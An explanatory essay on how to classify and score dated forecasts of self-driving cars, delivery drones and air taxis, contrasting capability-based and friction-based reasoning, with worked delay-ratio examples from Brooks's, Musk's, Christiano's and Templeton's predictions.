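# Forecasting self-driving cars, delivery drones and air taxis: skepticism about cost versus skepticism about capability

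## What was forecast, and the steps from demonstration to everyday service

During the 2010s, companies, analysts and critics published many forecasts with dates attached about self-driving cars, small drones that deliver parcels, and electric aircraft that carry a few passengers over a city. Some expected ordinary service within a few years, while others expected it to take decades. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, published his own forecasts with dates on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints a 2017 snapshot of twenty predictions about self-driving cars by senior executives, eighteen of which fell due by the end of 2025.

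Some of these forecasters made capability-based forecasts, which are dated predictions that rest mainly on what the machine can or cannot do, such as whether a car can handle a junction it has never seen or whether a battery can lift the load. Others made friction-based forecasts, which rest mainly on cost, operations, regulation or the pace of adoption. Deployment friction is whatever delays the use of a machine that already works, such as a missing permit, a staff shortage or a price that nobody will pay.

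People who forecast artificial intelligence also have to choose between dating its economic effects from what a model can do in a test and asking how long employers, regulators and customers will take to put it to use. The transport forecasts are useful for both approaches because they include specific years, many of which have passed. Brooks thinks that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change across the whole economy each move at their own speed, and that many people go wrong by assuming a single speed for all four. He is describing his own method, so his account needs checking against the record.

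### The three machines

As Brooks recalls, "self-driving car" first meant a family car that would take its owner anywhere with nobody driving. It now usually means a robotaxi, a driverless car that passengers hail through an app. The difference matters for a forecast because a private car has to go where its owner wants to go, while a robotaxi company can choose its streets, keep the cars in its own depots and send someone out when one gets stuck. After more than doubling in 2025, the world's commercial robotaxi fleet had about 8,000 vehicles in roughly 20 cities, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026).

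Delivery drones are small uncrewed aircraft that carry parcels from a shop or depot to a customer. Their commercial use depends heavily on flight beyond visual line of sight, meaning out of the operator's direct view, because a drone that someone must watch all the way to the door saves very little labour. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that American rules dating from 2016 require a pilot or a chain of observers to keep most commercial drones in view for the whole flight unless the operator has an individual waiver.

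Some drones make deliveries out of their operators' sight under waivers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) counts the wider use of these waivers among the agency's accomplishments. A proposed rule called Part 108 would replace case-by-case permission with approval of the operator, who could then fly in many places without asking again. The law required the FAA to issue the final rule by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule had been under federal review since July and was still under review on 3 December.

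Air taxis are electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, for trips of about 10 to 150 miles. Some look like large versions of a toy quadcopter. Others tilt their propellers forward once airborne and fly on wings. The Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026) traces the idea of an on-demand city network to a 2016 paper by the ride-hailing company Uber. Brooks notes that in 2018 the older phrase "flying car" still meant a vehicle that could also drive on roads.

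Most air taxis will have a pilot at first. Of the four main American developers, Archer, Beta and Joby are seeking approval for piloted designs, and only Wisk is seeking approval for one with no pilot on board. Air taxis therefore test forecasts about autonomy much less directly than cars and drones do. They mainly test forecasts about electric flight, aviation regulation and the price of a seat.

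### Levels of automation and remote assistance

Forecasts about cars often name a "level". The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that people in the industry usually call *J3016*. They run from 0 to 5 and describe how a feature of the car divides the work between system and human:

- At levels 0 to 2 a human is driving, with help at most in steering and speed.
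- At level 3 the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over when it signals.
- At level 4 the system drives and also deals with its own failures, by bringing the car to a safe stop if necessary. It does so only within set conditions, such as one district in good weather.
- At level 5 those limits disappear. The system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

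Level 5 is a large step up from level 4. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that a level 5 car can take a passenger to any destination, while a level 4 car without driver's controls cannot reach all of them. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that he knew of no company that claimed level 5.

Level 4, by contrast, can mean very little on its own. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition for decades. A forecaster who promised "level 4 by 2020" promised almost nothing without also specifying the roads, weather and hours of operation. Testing the car cannot settle such a forecast either, because the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and no complete test exists to verify the level.

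In remote assistance, people at a distance advise or direct a vehicle that cannot resolve a situation alone. For example, if a car stops for a large object in its lane, a remote worker might look through the car's cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the system to proceed. The system still does the driving. In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes in real time, which SAE International does not count as automation. AVSC (2023), guidance from an industry safety consortium, makes the same distinction by excluding direct control of the vehicle from remote assistance.

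Waymo, the Google sister company that leads the American robotaxi business, told critics in Congress that its remote assistants do not steer or drive the cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that a separate team for crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 cars.

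None of the seven companies that the senator questioned would disclose how often its remote operators step in. Brooks writes that help is believed to come every few miles, but gives no source.

A car that needs remote help can still count as level 4 under SAE International's definitions. SAE illustrates remote assistance with level 4 cars, one of which receives a new path around roadworks from a distant human. A car would drop to level 3 only if it relied on a person to take over when something failed. By these definitions, Brooks is wrong to say that remote assistance falls short of what level 4 promises. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey makes the weaker claim that the practice raises questions about how autonomous the vehicles really are.

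But Brooks has a better point about money and staffing. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for human confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but stationary cars also blocked junctions, which Waymo blamed on a backlog of requests. Brooks infers that too few people were on duty to answer them.

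### Five milestones

"Self-driving cars will arrive by 2020" could mean that one will complete a test drive by then or that they will make up a third of all traffic. Five milestones distinguish the possible meanings.

| Milestone | What must be in place |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | A machine that completes the task under chosen conditions; permission to test |
| First service without a person on board or in direct control (passengers aside) | Reliability good enough that nobody has to stand ready to take over; permission to operate that way; remote staff |
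| Paid public service | Permission to carry the public or its goods for money; insurance; a depot with people to clean, charge and repair; some willing customers |
| Service in many places | Factory production; permission, staff and depots in each new place; a unit cost that the business can bear, or investors who will cover the loss |
| A substantial share of all trips or deliveries | A price and a waiting time that beat the ordinary car or van; mass production; customers who change their habits |

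A failure rate that is acceptable in a demonstration can be too high for a public service. A car that needs rescuing once in every thousand trips will almost certainly get through a demonstration without trouble. A fleet of such cars making 10,000 trips a day will need about ten rescues a day, each with a street blocked while a worker travels to the car. So a forecaster can describe a flawless demonstration accurately and still be far off in predicting when a public service will start.

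Unit cost is the full cost of one paid mile or one delivery, including vehicle, staff, energy, upkeep and insurance. A company can ignore it in a demonstration and subsidise it in a first city, but it becomes hard to ignore as the fleet grows.

Staff costs are easy to overestimate or underestimate. If a worker earns *w* an hour and looks after *n* vehicles, the labour cost per vehicle-hour is *w/n*. A taxi driver looks after one vehicle. With one remote assistant for 43 cars, the cost falls to about 2 per cent of the assistant's hourly wage. But a taxi driver also cleans the car, refuels it and shuts doors that passengers leave open. Brooks describes gig workers whom Waymo pays around $20 for minor fixes such as closing a door, and depot staff who clean and recharge the cars. A proper unit cost includes all this labour and is calculated per paid mile, so a car that waits half the day for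 a customer costs more per mile than a busy one.

Permission comes in stages too, most visibly in aviation. The FAA issues experimental certificates that allow test flights of prototypes. Ordinary commercial passenger service requires type certification, which is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design as safe. The developer and the FAA first agree which standards apply. The developer then builds prototypes, tests them on the ground and in the air, and often redesigns and tests again. Engines and propellers need their own type certificates. According to the Congressional Research Service, the process can take five to nine years for a new type.

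Even then, the company has approval only for a design. To build the aircraft in quantity, it needs a production certificate, which requires proof that its factory can reliably reproduce the design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. As of June 2026, the FAA had certified no air taxis, while the Chinese authority had fully approved two.

The milestones do not always come in order. An air taxi with a pilot can enter paid service and spread to many cities without ever reaching the second milestone. Regulators can also allow limited flights early. Live Science's *The first flying taxis could start operating in 2026* describes an FAA programme that lets uncertified aircraft fly in controlled trials, and a plan in the United Arab Emirates to approve flights on a few restricted routes. Permission alone does not achieve the later milestones. In Aviation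 Week's *Waypoint*, published in November 2026, industry officials call the coming American drone rule a starting point for commercial scale.

### Two kinds of reasoning, each hopeful or doubtful

Forecasters can predict an early or a late date for everyday service whether they reason from what the technology can do or from what it costs.

| | Hopeful: an early date | Doubtful: a late date, or never |
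|---|---|---|
| **Capability-based** | The prototype already copes with most situations and improves every year, so the rest will follow soon. | Rare situations or awkward physics will defeat the machine for a long time yet. |
| **Friction-based** | Without a driver or a fuel bill the service will be so cheap that customers and investors will rush to it. | Approval, staff, depots and factories take years and money, so even a working machine will spread slowly. |

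Air taxis provide examples for most of the table. Richard Brown, an aerodynamics consultant, is skeptical about their capability. He warned in a Live Science interview that aircraft with several interacting rotors may be especially prone to a sudden loss of thrust that already causes helicopter accidents. The optimistic argument about cost is that electric motors are simpler and more efficient than engines, which would make aircraft cheaper. Lower fares would then attract more passengers, and the added demand would justify larger factories that could build aircraft for even less.

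Bill Sweetman, an aerospace analyst, examines the same costs and reaches the opposite conclusion. Take-off and landing drain the battery very fast, and he points to filings by Beta suggesting that its aircraft would need new batteries every year. He also doubts that the airspace over a city can safely hold the hundreds or thousands of aircraft needed to bring the price down. The disagreement is partly about whether higher production and lower costs will begin to reinforce each other, which the hopeful forecaster assumes and Sweetman doubts.

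One of the original reasons for wanting a self-driving car was to save the driver's wage, which would radically change the economics of taxis. Anyone who reasoned from that saving alone had grounds to forecast robotaxis very early, because a business with so much to gain should attract money and move quickly. Brooks starts from the same saving, subtracts the cost of remote staff, and expects slower growth.

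For this reason, a fair comparison needs both hopeful and doubtful forecasts in each row of the table. Comparing hopeful engineers with doubtful accountants would compare optimism with pessimism and obscure the differences in their kinds of reasoning.

The rows of the table are also less distinct than they look. A regulator may withhold a permit because the machine has not yet been shown to be safe, so the missing permit is partly a matter of capability. A robotaxi may keep to certain streets because its software cannot manage the rest, or because serving the rest would be unprofitable. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may set a car's operating limits with revenue and business risk in mind. A map of where the cars run does not show which reason applies. A forecast's row depends on the argument its author gave when naming the year.

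## How to sort and score a deployment forecast

Two people can compare the same forecast with the same events and still disagree about whether it came true. Usually they disagree about what the forecaster meant, so most of the work of scoring comes before any arithmetic. It takes five steps:

1. Find the forecaster's original words.
2. Fix the milestone and the place.
3. Classify the main reason the forecaster gave.
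4. Find the date on which the event happened, if it has happened.
5. Compute the error.

The order matters. Someone who looks up the event first will be tempted to pick whichever milestone fits it.

### Wording, milestone and reason

Brooks (2020) quotes Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, as forecasting in April 2019 that there would be "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020. But according to a news report that Brooks quotes in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the forecast was for a million cars with self-driving hardware. Tesla could have met this second forecast without running a single robotaxi, because a car with the right hardware may still need a driver for every mile.

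Even careful record-keepers make mistakes. Brooks says he has never changed the dates in his 2018 table, but his original post gives "no earlier than 2022" for the first driverless taxi service with fixed pick-up points, while his scorecards from 2022 onwards give 2021. A service that opened in 2021 would have refuted the original forecast but not the later version.

The next step is to fix a milestone that someone could check. Brooks gave Musk a good one, which Zona-M's *This year, let's talk electric, not driverless* (2021) reproduces. He proposed counting the Tesla taxis on ordinary streets on 31 December 2020 that had no human safety driver and let paying members of the public choose the destination. He correctly predicted zero. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors promised autonomous vehicles by 1960, according to Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, as cited in Brooks's *Predictions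 Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022). That promise has no specific milestone. If the surrounding text doesn't make clear what a forecast meant, the fair course is to score the easiest and hardest readings and report both.

Next, the scorer sorts the forecast by the reason given for it. Many forecasters give several reasons, so the scorer needs two tests. The forecast is friction-based if the forecaster's argument would still lead to about the same year had the machine worked perfectly from the day of the forecast. It is capability-based if the argument would still lead to about the same year had permits, staff and money been unlimited. If the argument passes both tests or neither, the scorer labels the forecast "mixed" and leaves it out of any comparison between friction-based and capability-based forecasts.

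Brooks's 2018 forecasts for driverless taxis are mostly friction-based. He wrote that sensor prices still had to fall a long way, that companies had to work out how the cars would deal with passengers, and that regulations and liability rules were not yet in place. A perfect driving system would have removed few of those obstacles. But he also referred readers to his earlier post about temporary road signs and streets where nobody can follow traffic law to the letter, and those are partly problems of capability.

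### The delay ratio

Let *s* be the date of the forecast, *p* the predicted date and *e* the date of the event. The delay ratio is the time the event took divided by the time the forecaster allowed:

*R* = (*e* − *s*) / (*p* − *s*)

If someone said in 2015 that a service would open in 2020, and it opened in 2025, it took 10 years instead of the predicted 5, so *R* = 10/5 = 2. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, a higher ratio means the predicted date was too early, and a lower one means it was too late. The ratio is more informative than the error in years because a two-year miss is poor for a forecast about next year but excellent for one about 2050.

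Ratios have one awkward property. Late events can produce any value from 1 upwards, while early events all fall between 0 and 1. Take a forecaster who allowed half the necessary time once (*R* = 2) and twice the necessary time once (*R* = 0.5). The two errors are equally large and point in opposite directions, but the average ratio is 1.25, which wrongly suggests a habit of naming dates too early. The logarithm fixes this:

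*L* = log₂ *R*

Each unit of *L* is a factor of two, so the two errors become +1 and −1 and average zero. Across many forecasts, the average of *L* shows which way a forecaster tends to err, and the average of its absolute value shows how large the errors are, regardless of direction.

Brooks counts a "by 2018" forecast as correct if the event happened during 2018, so "by" a year means by 31 December of that year. "No earlier than" a year means 1 January or later. When only the year of an event is clear, a scorer can use the middle of that year. An event counts from the first day on which every condition in the forecast's wording was met at once. Waymo had cars with nobody at the wheel in Chandler, Arizona, in 2019, but Brooks was right not to count them as a taxi service in a major city, because Chandler is a suburb of Phoenix and Waymo had approved the riders in advance.

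When someone repeats a forecast with a later date, only the first version should count, with the revisions listed beside it. Brooks (2025) found eleven years in a row in which Musk had predicted the same self-driving milestone for the following year. Scoring all eleven predictions would give Musk eleven times the weight of someone who made one, and the later misses would look smaller because each would be measured from a new target date.

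### Events that have not happened yet

If the event has not happened, today's date replaces *e* and the ratio is only a lower bound. Musk allowed about 1.7 years for a million robotaxis. By early December 2026, about 7.6 years had passed and the world still had far fewer than a million commercial robotaxis, so the ratio is at least 4.5.

Leaving out forecasts whose events haven't happened yet would be a bad mistake. They include many of the worst forecasts, so dropping them makes optimistic forecasters look better than they were. The median is useful here because it will stay the same however late the remaining events happen, provided that fewer than half of the forecasts are unresolved and their lower bounds are already above the median.

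No-earlier-than forecasts need separate treatment, because they are wrong only if the event happens before the date given. A reader involved with the forecasting platform Metaculus asked Brooks whether his dates marked a 50 per cent chance. Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" the events would not come sooner. His dates are therefore lower bounds, and his best guesses were presumably later.

In a Hacker News discussion headed *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one commenter complained that "flying cars no earlier than 2025" would still be true if they came in 2060. Another replied that Brooks was answering executives who had promised much earlier dates. Both have a point, and together they suggest a rule for scoring no-earlier-than forecasts. The forecaster gets credit against a named rival who gave an earlier date, once that date has passed without the event, but no extra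 credit for any further years that pass without it.

When a forecaster says something won't happen before a certain date, a very long wait after that date counts somewhat against them. Brooks predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. None did, but by 2022 he had marked the forecast as too optimistic because nobody seemed to be working on the idea. He asked whether he deserved credit for it, and he doesn't deserve much, because he had expected people to try.

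### A worked example: Brooks's 2032 forecast

On 1 January 2018 Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service "with arbitrary pick and drop off locations" would come to a major US city, or a restricted part of one, no earlier than 2032. He commented beside the forecast that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this.

The milestone is public service in one large American city, and the main reason is friction. Brooks himself wrote in January 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his forecast. If we date the milestone to the middle of 2024, it took 6.5 years. Brooks had allowed 14, slightly more than twice the time needed, so *R* = 6.5/14, or about 0.46, and *L* is about −1.1.

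That figure understates how badly he missed. If his best guess had been 2040, for example, the ratio would be 6.5/22, or about 0.30. He had also claimed certainty, which makes the miss worse than it would be for a forecaster who had expressed some doubt.

But Brooks does not accept that the event has happened, because people at a distance help the cars. The score depends on who is right:

| What the service must do | Date of the event | *R* | Result |
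|---|---|---|---|
| Run with nobody on board to drive | 2024 | about 0.46 | Refuted, about eight years too pessimistic |
| Run without remote assistance as well | Not by December 2026 | above 0.64 | Still stands |
| Make money | No public figures | unknown | Cannot be scored |

### Does remote assistance disqualify the service?

Brooks begins his case for the strict reading by saying that in 2018 people took a self-driving car to mean one with nobody "in the loop at a company office". He set this condition before Waymo succeeded, writing in a comment dated 1 January 2019 that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely".

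Brooks also argues that paying remote staff offsets some of the savings on wages. The AI critic Gary Marcus made the same argument in 2023 about Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, he doubted that any product needing such frequent help could make a profit. Brooks also complains that Waymo sometimes drops him half a block from home, even in the rain, so the locations are not quite "arbitrary", as his wording requires.

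Several Hacker News commenters accused Brooks of redefining his forecast to protect it, and much in his own writing supports them. In the 2018 post, he did not mention remote staff, and his comparison was with what a passenger can get from Uber or Lyft. His 2019 comment rules out remote operation, which differs from the remote assistance that Waymo's cars receive.

Brooks has also applied the condition inconsistently. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) described his rides with Cruise as "truly driverless". After reports about Cruise's remote staff appeared later that year, he wrote that the cars were not driverless at all. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) agreed to count services with remote help when judging his forecast that 50 large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He expects that forecast to hold whether or not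 they count. He still excludes them when judging the 2032 forecast, which fails if they count.

The cost argument is also weaker than it looks. As one commenter pointed out, factory automation paid off when an operator could go from running one machine to running eight. Each Waymo assistant on duty covers several times that many cars.

Another problem with the strict reading is that nobody outside the companies can tell when the event has occurred. Brooks wrote that Cruise's staff had intervened in almost 5 per cent of rides, while Gizmodo reported that the cars received help as often as every four to five miles. Those figures are hard to reconcile for city trips of a few miles. Without published data and an agreed unit and threshold for human help, a forecaster can treat the strict forecast as unresolved indefinitely.

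So the forecast should count as refuted, with the strict reading noted beside it. Brooks had a better defence, because he wrote in 2018 that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" whose owners were actually making money. That condition was there from the start, and it suits a friction-based forecast. This forecast might even hold under it, but the public would need to see Waymo's accounts to check.

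A fair scorer has to apply the same reading, strict or loose, to both hopeful and doubtful forecasters. Brooks finds that none of the executive predictions due by 2025 has come true, even late. On the looser reading, an executive who promised only a driverless taxi service in one city would have been late, and a scorer could calculate the ratio.

### Memory, marketing and hindsight

People remember spectacular failures and forecasters who publish their own scorecards more readily than an analyst who was wrong by two years. A sample drawn from memory will therefore exaggerate both how wrong the optimists were and how right the best-known skeptics were. It is safer to start from a list compiled before the results were known, such as the website from which Brooks took his snapshot of company predictions in March 2017. The original statements still need checking, because Brooks counted 23 predictions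 on the list in 2022 and 20 in 2026.

The date on which a forecast is scored also matters. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* called skeptics "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. Cruise had indeed stopped, but Waymo went on to provide 4 million rides that year, by its own count. Scoring every forecast on the same date prevents anyone from choosing a convenient low or high point.

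Dates announced by companies are hard to interpret because they are also advertisements. Musk gave his 2019 forecast at an event for investors. Brooks thinks many Tesla buyers paid for the driving software because they hoped their cars would earn money as taxis. Such a date may reflect what the company wanted customers to believe more than what its engineers expected. It still belongs in the record because people relied on it, but it should be labelled as coming from a forecaster with something to sell. Doubters can have interests too. Brooks runs a company that makes warehouse robots, and he contrasts them favourably with Waymo's cars because they work without remote operators.

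Hindsight distorts the classification by reason the most. A forecaster whose date has failed can nearly always find an argument that makes the forecast right after all. In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf warns that people who refit their old predictions in this way never learn from them. Brooks's explanations have also shifted. In 2018 he stressed sensors, operations, regulation and liability, but by 2025 his main argument concerned remote staff. The later argument may be good, but he did not give it as a reason for choosing 2032, so it cannot count in classifying the forecast.

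## Self-driving cars: forecasts from what the technology could do

Driverless taxis arrived later than most engineers and executives had predicted in the 2010s, and they still serve only a few dozen cities worldwide. How badly a forecast failed depends heavily on the milestone it named, so scoring the forecasts has to start with the date each milestone was reached.

### The record up to December 2026

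In 2015, Google sent a car onto a public road for the first time with nobody inside who could take over. It had already tested self-driving cars in traffic for years with employees behind the wheel. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, Brooks (2023) recalls riding in one in April 2012. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) nonetheless describes the 2015 car as the first self-driving car on a public road.

Google's project, which had become Waymo, took another five years to launch a public service. It opened its paid driverless rides to anyone in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, and to anyone in San Francisco in June 2024. By the end of 2025 it served five American cities. On 1 September 2026 it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By then it had more than 4,000 vehicles and gave more than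 500,000 rides a week (MATR, *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities*, 2026). Herger counted 15 metropolitan areas by late October (*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026).

Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city, so outsiders estimate it. The table sets the August 2025 estimates that Brooks reprints beside Bloomberg's estimates from a year later, which Herger (2026) relays in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*

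| Area | August 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 800 | more than 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 500 | more than 900 |
| Phoenix | 400 | more than 500 |
| Austin | 100 | more than 300 |
| Atlanta | 36 | more than 200 |
| Miami | none | more than 200 |
| Nashville | none | more than 100 |
| Dallas | none | 100 |
| Other new areas | none | from a few dozen to just over 50 each |

Waymo's fleet more than doubled in a year, but about two thirds of the cars are in the first three areas. State data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, show 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. That is perhaps 70 per cent of all Waymo's rides. Waymo has therefore reached the fourth milestone, service in many places, but its service is thin in most of them. It is nowhere near the fifth, a substantial share of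 all trips.

Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. Zoox, which Amazon owns, charges for rides in Las Vegas and offers free rides in San Francisco. Tesla began a limited service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. By November 2026 it was running cars without a supervisor on board in five cities in Texas and three in Florida, but its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried one.

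Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who once advised Google's car team, thinks Tesla's newest cars are probably still supervised, but remotely. In *Robocars*, he argues that every developer watches its cars remotely after first removing the employee from them, and that Tesla has not yet claimed to have reached even that stage. Remote watching alone would not keep Tesla from the second milestone, but having a remote employee ready to brake or steer would, because that person would be in direct control whenever it mattered.

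Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run the main driverless fleets in China. The International Energy Agency put the number of commercial robotaxis worldwide at about 8,000 after 2025. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in early 2026, which leaves roughly 5,000 for all other operators, most of them presumably Chinese.

Europe had no fully driverless passenger service by October 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

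### The hopeful forecasts

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. If the Phoenix service counts as fulfilling that forecast, it took eight years, so the delay ratio is about 1.6.

The forecast by Chris Urmson, who then led Google's car project, is harder to score. In a talk in March 2015, he said that his elder son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy did not need one. This was an aim as much as a forecast. A driverless service opened to the public after 5.6 years, which gives a ratio of about 1.2. But that service was in suburban Phoenix, so a teenager in California would still have needed to learn to drive. If the milestone is that most American teenagers can do without a licence, the ratio is at least 2.6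 and still rising, because that has not happened yet.

Most of the other forecasts below come from Gizmodo Australia, which collected them in 2021 to make fun of them. They therefore over-represent failures and cannot show how wrong the typical engineer was. Where only the year of a forecast is clear, the ratio uses the middle of that year.

| Forecaster | Year | What the forecast promised | What happened | Delay ratio |
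|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers by 2020 | Not yet | at least 2.1 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | Owners can summon an empty car across the country in about two years | Not yet | at least 5.4 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft trips in fully autonomous cars within five years | Not yet | at least 2.0 |
| Ford | 2016 | Its own robotaxis with no steering wheel by 2021 | Not yet | at least 1.9 |
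| Honda | 2017 | A level 3 car on the market by 2020 | March 2021 | about 1.1 |

Honda's forecast was the most accurate. It was also the least ambitious, because a level 3 car can hand control to a human when its system cannot handle a situation. Zimmer's forecast for Lyft was the most ambitious. It required working driverless cars, enough of them to serve a national ride-hailing network, and customers willing to ride in them, all within five years. Driverless cars carry some Lyft passengers today, but human drivers still carry most.

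Some forecasts were hedged in ways that make them almost impossible to score. In 2016 Business Insider predicted that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020, but added that only some would be fully autonomous. The forecast may have been about right if it includes cars that steer themselves along a motorway under supervision, but it was wrong by a factor of thousands if only driverless cars count. Business Insider also predicted, without a hedge, that a car able to handle every situation on the road without a driver's help would debut in 2019, which did not happen.

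Brooks refuses to give forecasters an extra year for the pandemic, which interrupted testing in 2020. He argues that they predict dates that are too early because they underestimate how many things can go wrong, and that anyone who makes an allowance for Covid will soon have to make one for a lack of customers too. This seems right, because a five-year forecast should allow for a bad year even if nobody could have predicted the cause.

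### Musk's record

Musk's forecasts deserve separate treatment because he has made so many and they require so much of the technology. In January 2016 he wrote that within about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a Tesla from New York, as Al-Sibai recalls in *This 2016 Elon Musk Prediction About the Future*. The car would have to drive itself across the country through all kinds of weather and roadworks, and charge itself on the way. Waymo has never promised anything similar. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis by 2020 had a ratio of at least 4.5 by December 2026, and the ratio for his cross-country forecast is even higher.

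Musk's shorter-term forecasts have done no better. In October 2025 he said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November he was promising to double the fleet, which Brooks puts at about 60 cars. He also wanted the service to reach Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but it reached none of them in time. Eleven months later, Tesla was running cars without a supervisor on board in Miami, Dallas and Houston.

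Musk usually got the timing wrong, but some of what he predicted did eventually happen. Multiplying the time left until his predicted date by five would have given a fairly accurate forecast for Dallas. But nobody could have known the right multiplier in advance, and for the million robotaxis it is still growing because they have not yet arrived.

### Brooks's twenty executives

Brooks found that none of the eighteen predictions by executives due by 2025 has come true, even late. This looks like the strongest evidence against the optimists. On his chart, arrows mark several predictions that he noticed the forecaster later retracted.

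This finding may depend on how the milestone is defined. Brooks describes the entries as predictions of when driverless cars "would be here", but an executive might have meant only that members of the public somewhere could pay for a ride in a car with nobody at the wheel. Phoenix met that condition in October 2020. The table shows how a forecast made in mid-2016 turns out under this looser definition.

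| Predicted date | Years allowed | Years taken | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2018 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| By the end of 2019 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| By the end of 2020 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.95 |
| By the end of 2021 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 0.78 |

If the forecasts are read loosely, as promising only a service somewhere, an executive who said 2018 was off by less than a factor of two, and one who said 2020 or 2021 was right. Brooks's conclusion that none of the forecasts was right holds only if the Phoenix service doesn't count, which is his view because it relies on remote staff, or if every forecast promised more than a service somewhere.

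Many of them surely promised more. A carmaker that says driverless cars will be here by 2020 normally means its own cars, in showrooms or at least on the streets of several cities, and no carmaker delivered that. Ford never produced its planned robotaxi with no steering wheel. Zoox built such a vehicle and began charging for rides in it in 2026. If Ford's forecast had been about the whole industry, its ratio would be about 1.8.

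Because the finding is based on missed product launches, it is good evidence that executives could not predict what their companies would sell, but much weaker evidence about whether engineers misjudged when the technology would first work.

### Two forecasts that came close

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a more careful optimistic forecast. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023, and he later made about a dozen similar bets. His reasoning was mostly about capability. He thought seven years was a long time and that skeptics were too confident that the technology's current limits would persist.

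Christiano lost the bet because Waymo and its rivals were still far short of ten cities in July 2023. He conceded in an essay, *Self-driving car bets* (2023), and concluded that the evidence available in 2016 had justified lower odds than he gave.

Christiano's forecast looks better now than it did when he paid the bet. Waymo went from five cities to 14 between the end of 2025 and September 2026, passing ten along the way. Christiano had allowed a little over seven years for this and it took about ten, or 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. The people who bet against him were right about 2023, but any of them who expected robotaxis to take decades to reach ten cities made a larger error than he did.

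Christiano's dozen lost bets should count as one loss in assessing his judgement, because they all depended on the same event. A forecaster who bets at even odds should also expect to lose about half the time. The case is useful because Christiano specified a number of cities, a deadline and a price, which almost none of the executives did.

Templeton came closer still with a date he gave as a joke. At a London conference in 2013, someone asked him when robotaxis would arrive there, and he answered 22 June 2026. In *Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), he calls the date "impossibly spot on" because by then three companies were waiting for regulators to let them start.

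Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. They were authorized to run 15 supervised vehicles, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. A week later, Kersley (2026) reported in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* that the driverless version would not launch until after 2026.

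But Templeton's ratio is only slightly above 1. He allowed almost 13 years, so each extra year of waiting adds less than 0.1. If London gets a driverless service at the end of 2027, the wait will have been about a tenth longer than he allowed.

Templeton may have known something the executives did not, since he says the joke rested on his real forecasts at the time. But one good forecast is weak evidence, especially when the forecaster himself brings it up thirteen years later. The forecast belongs under "mixed" because, without the argument he would have given in 2013, a scorer cannot tell whether he expected the delay to come from the cars or from the authorities.

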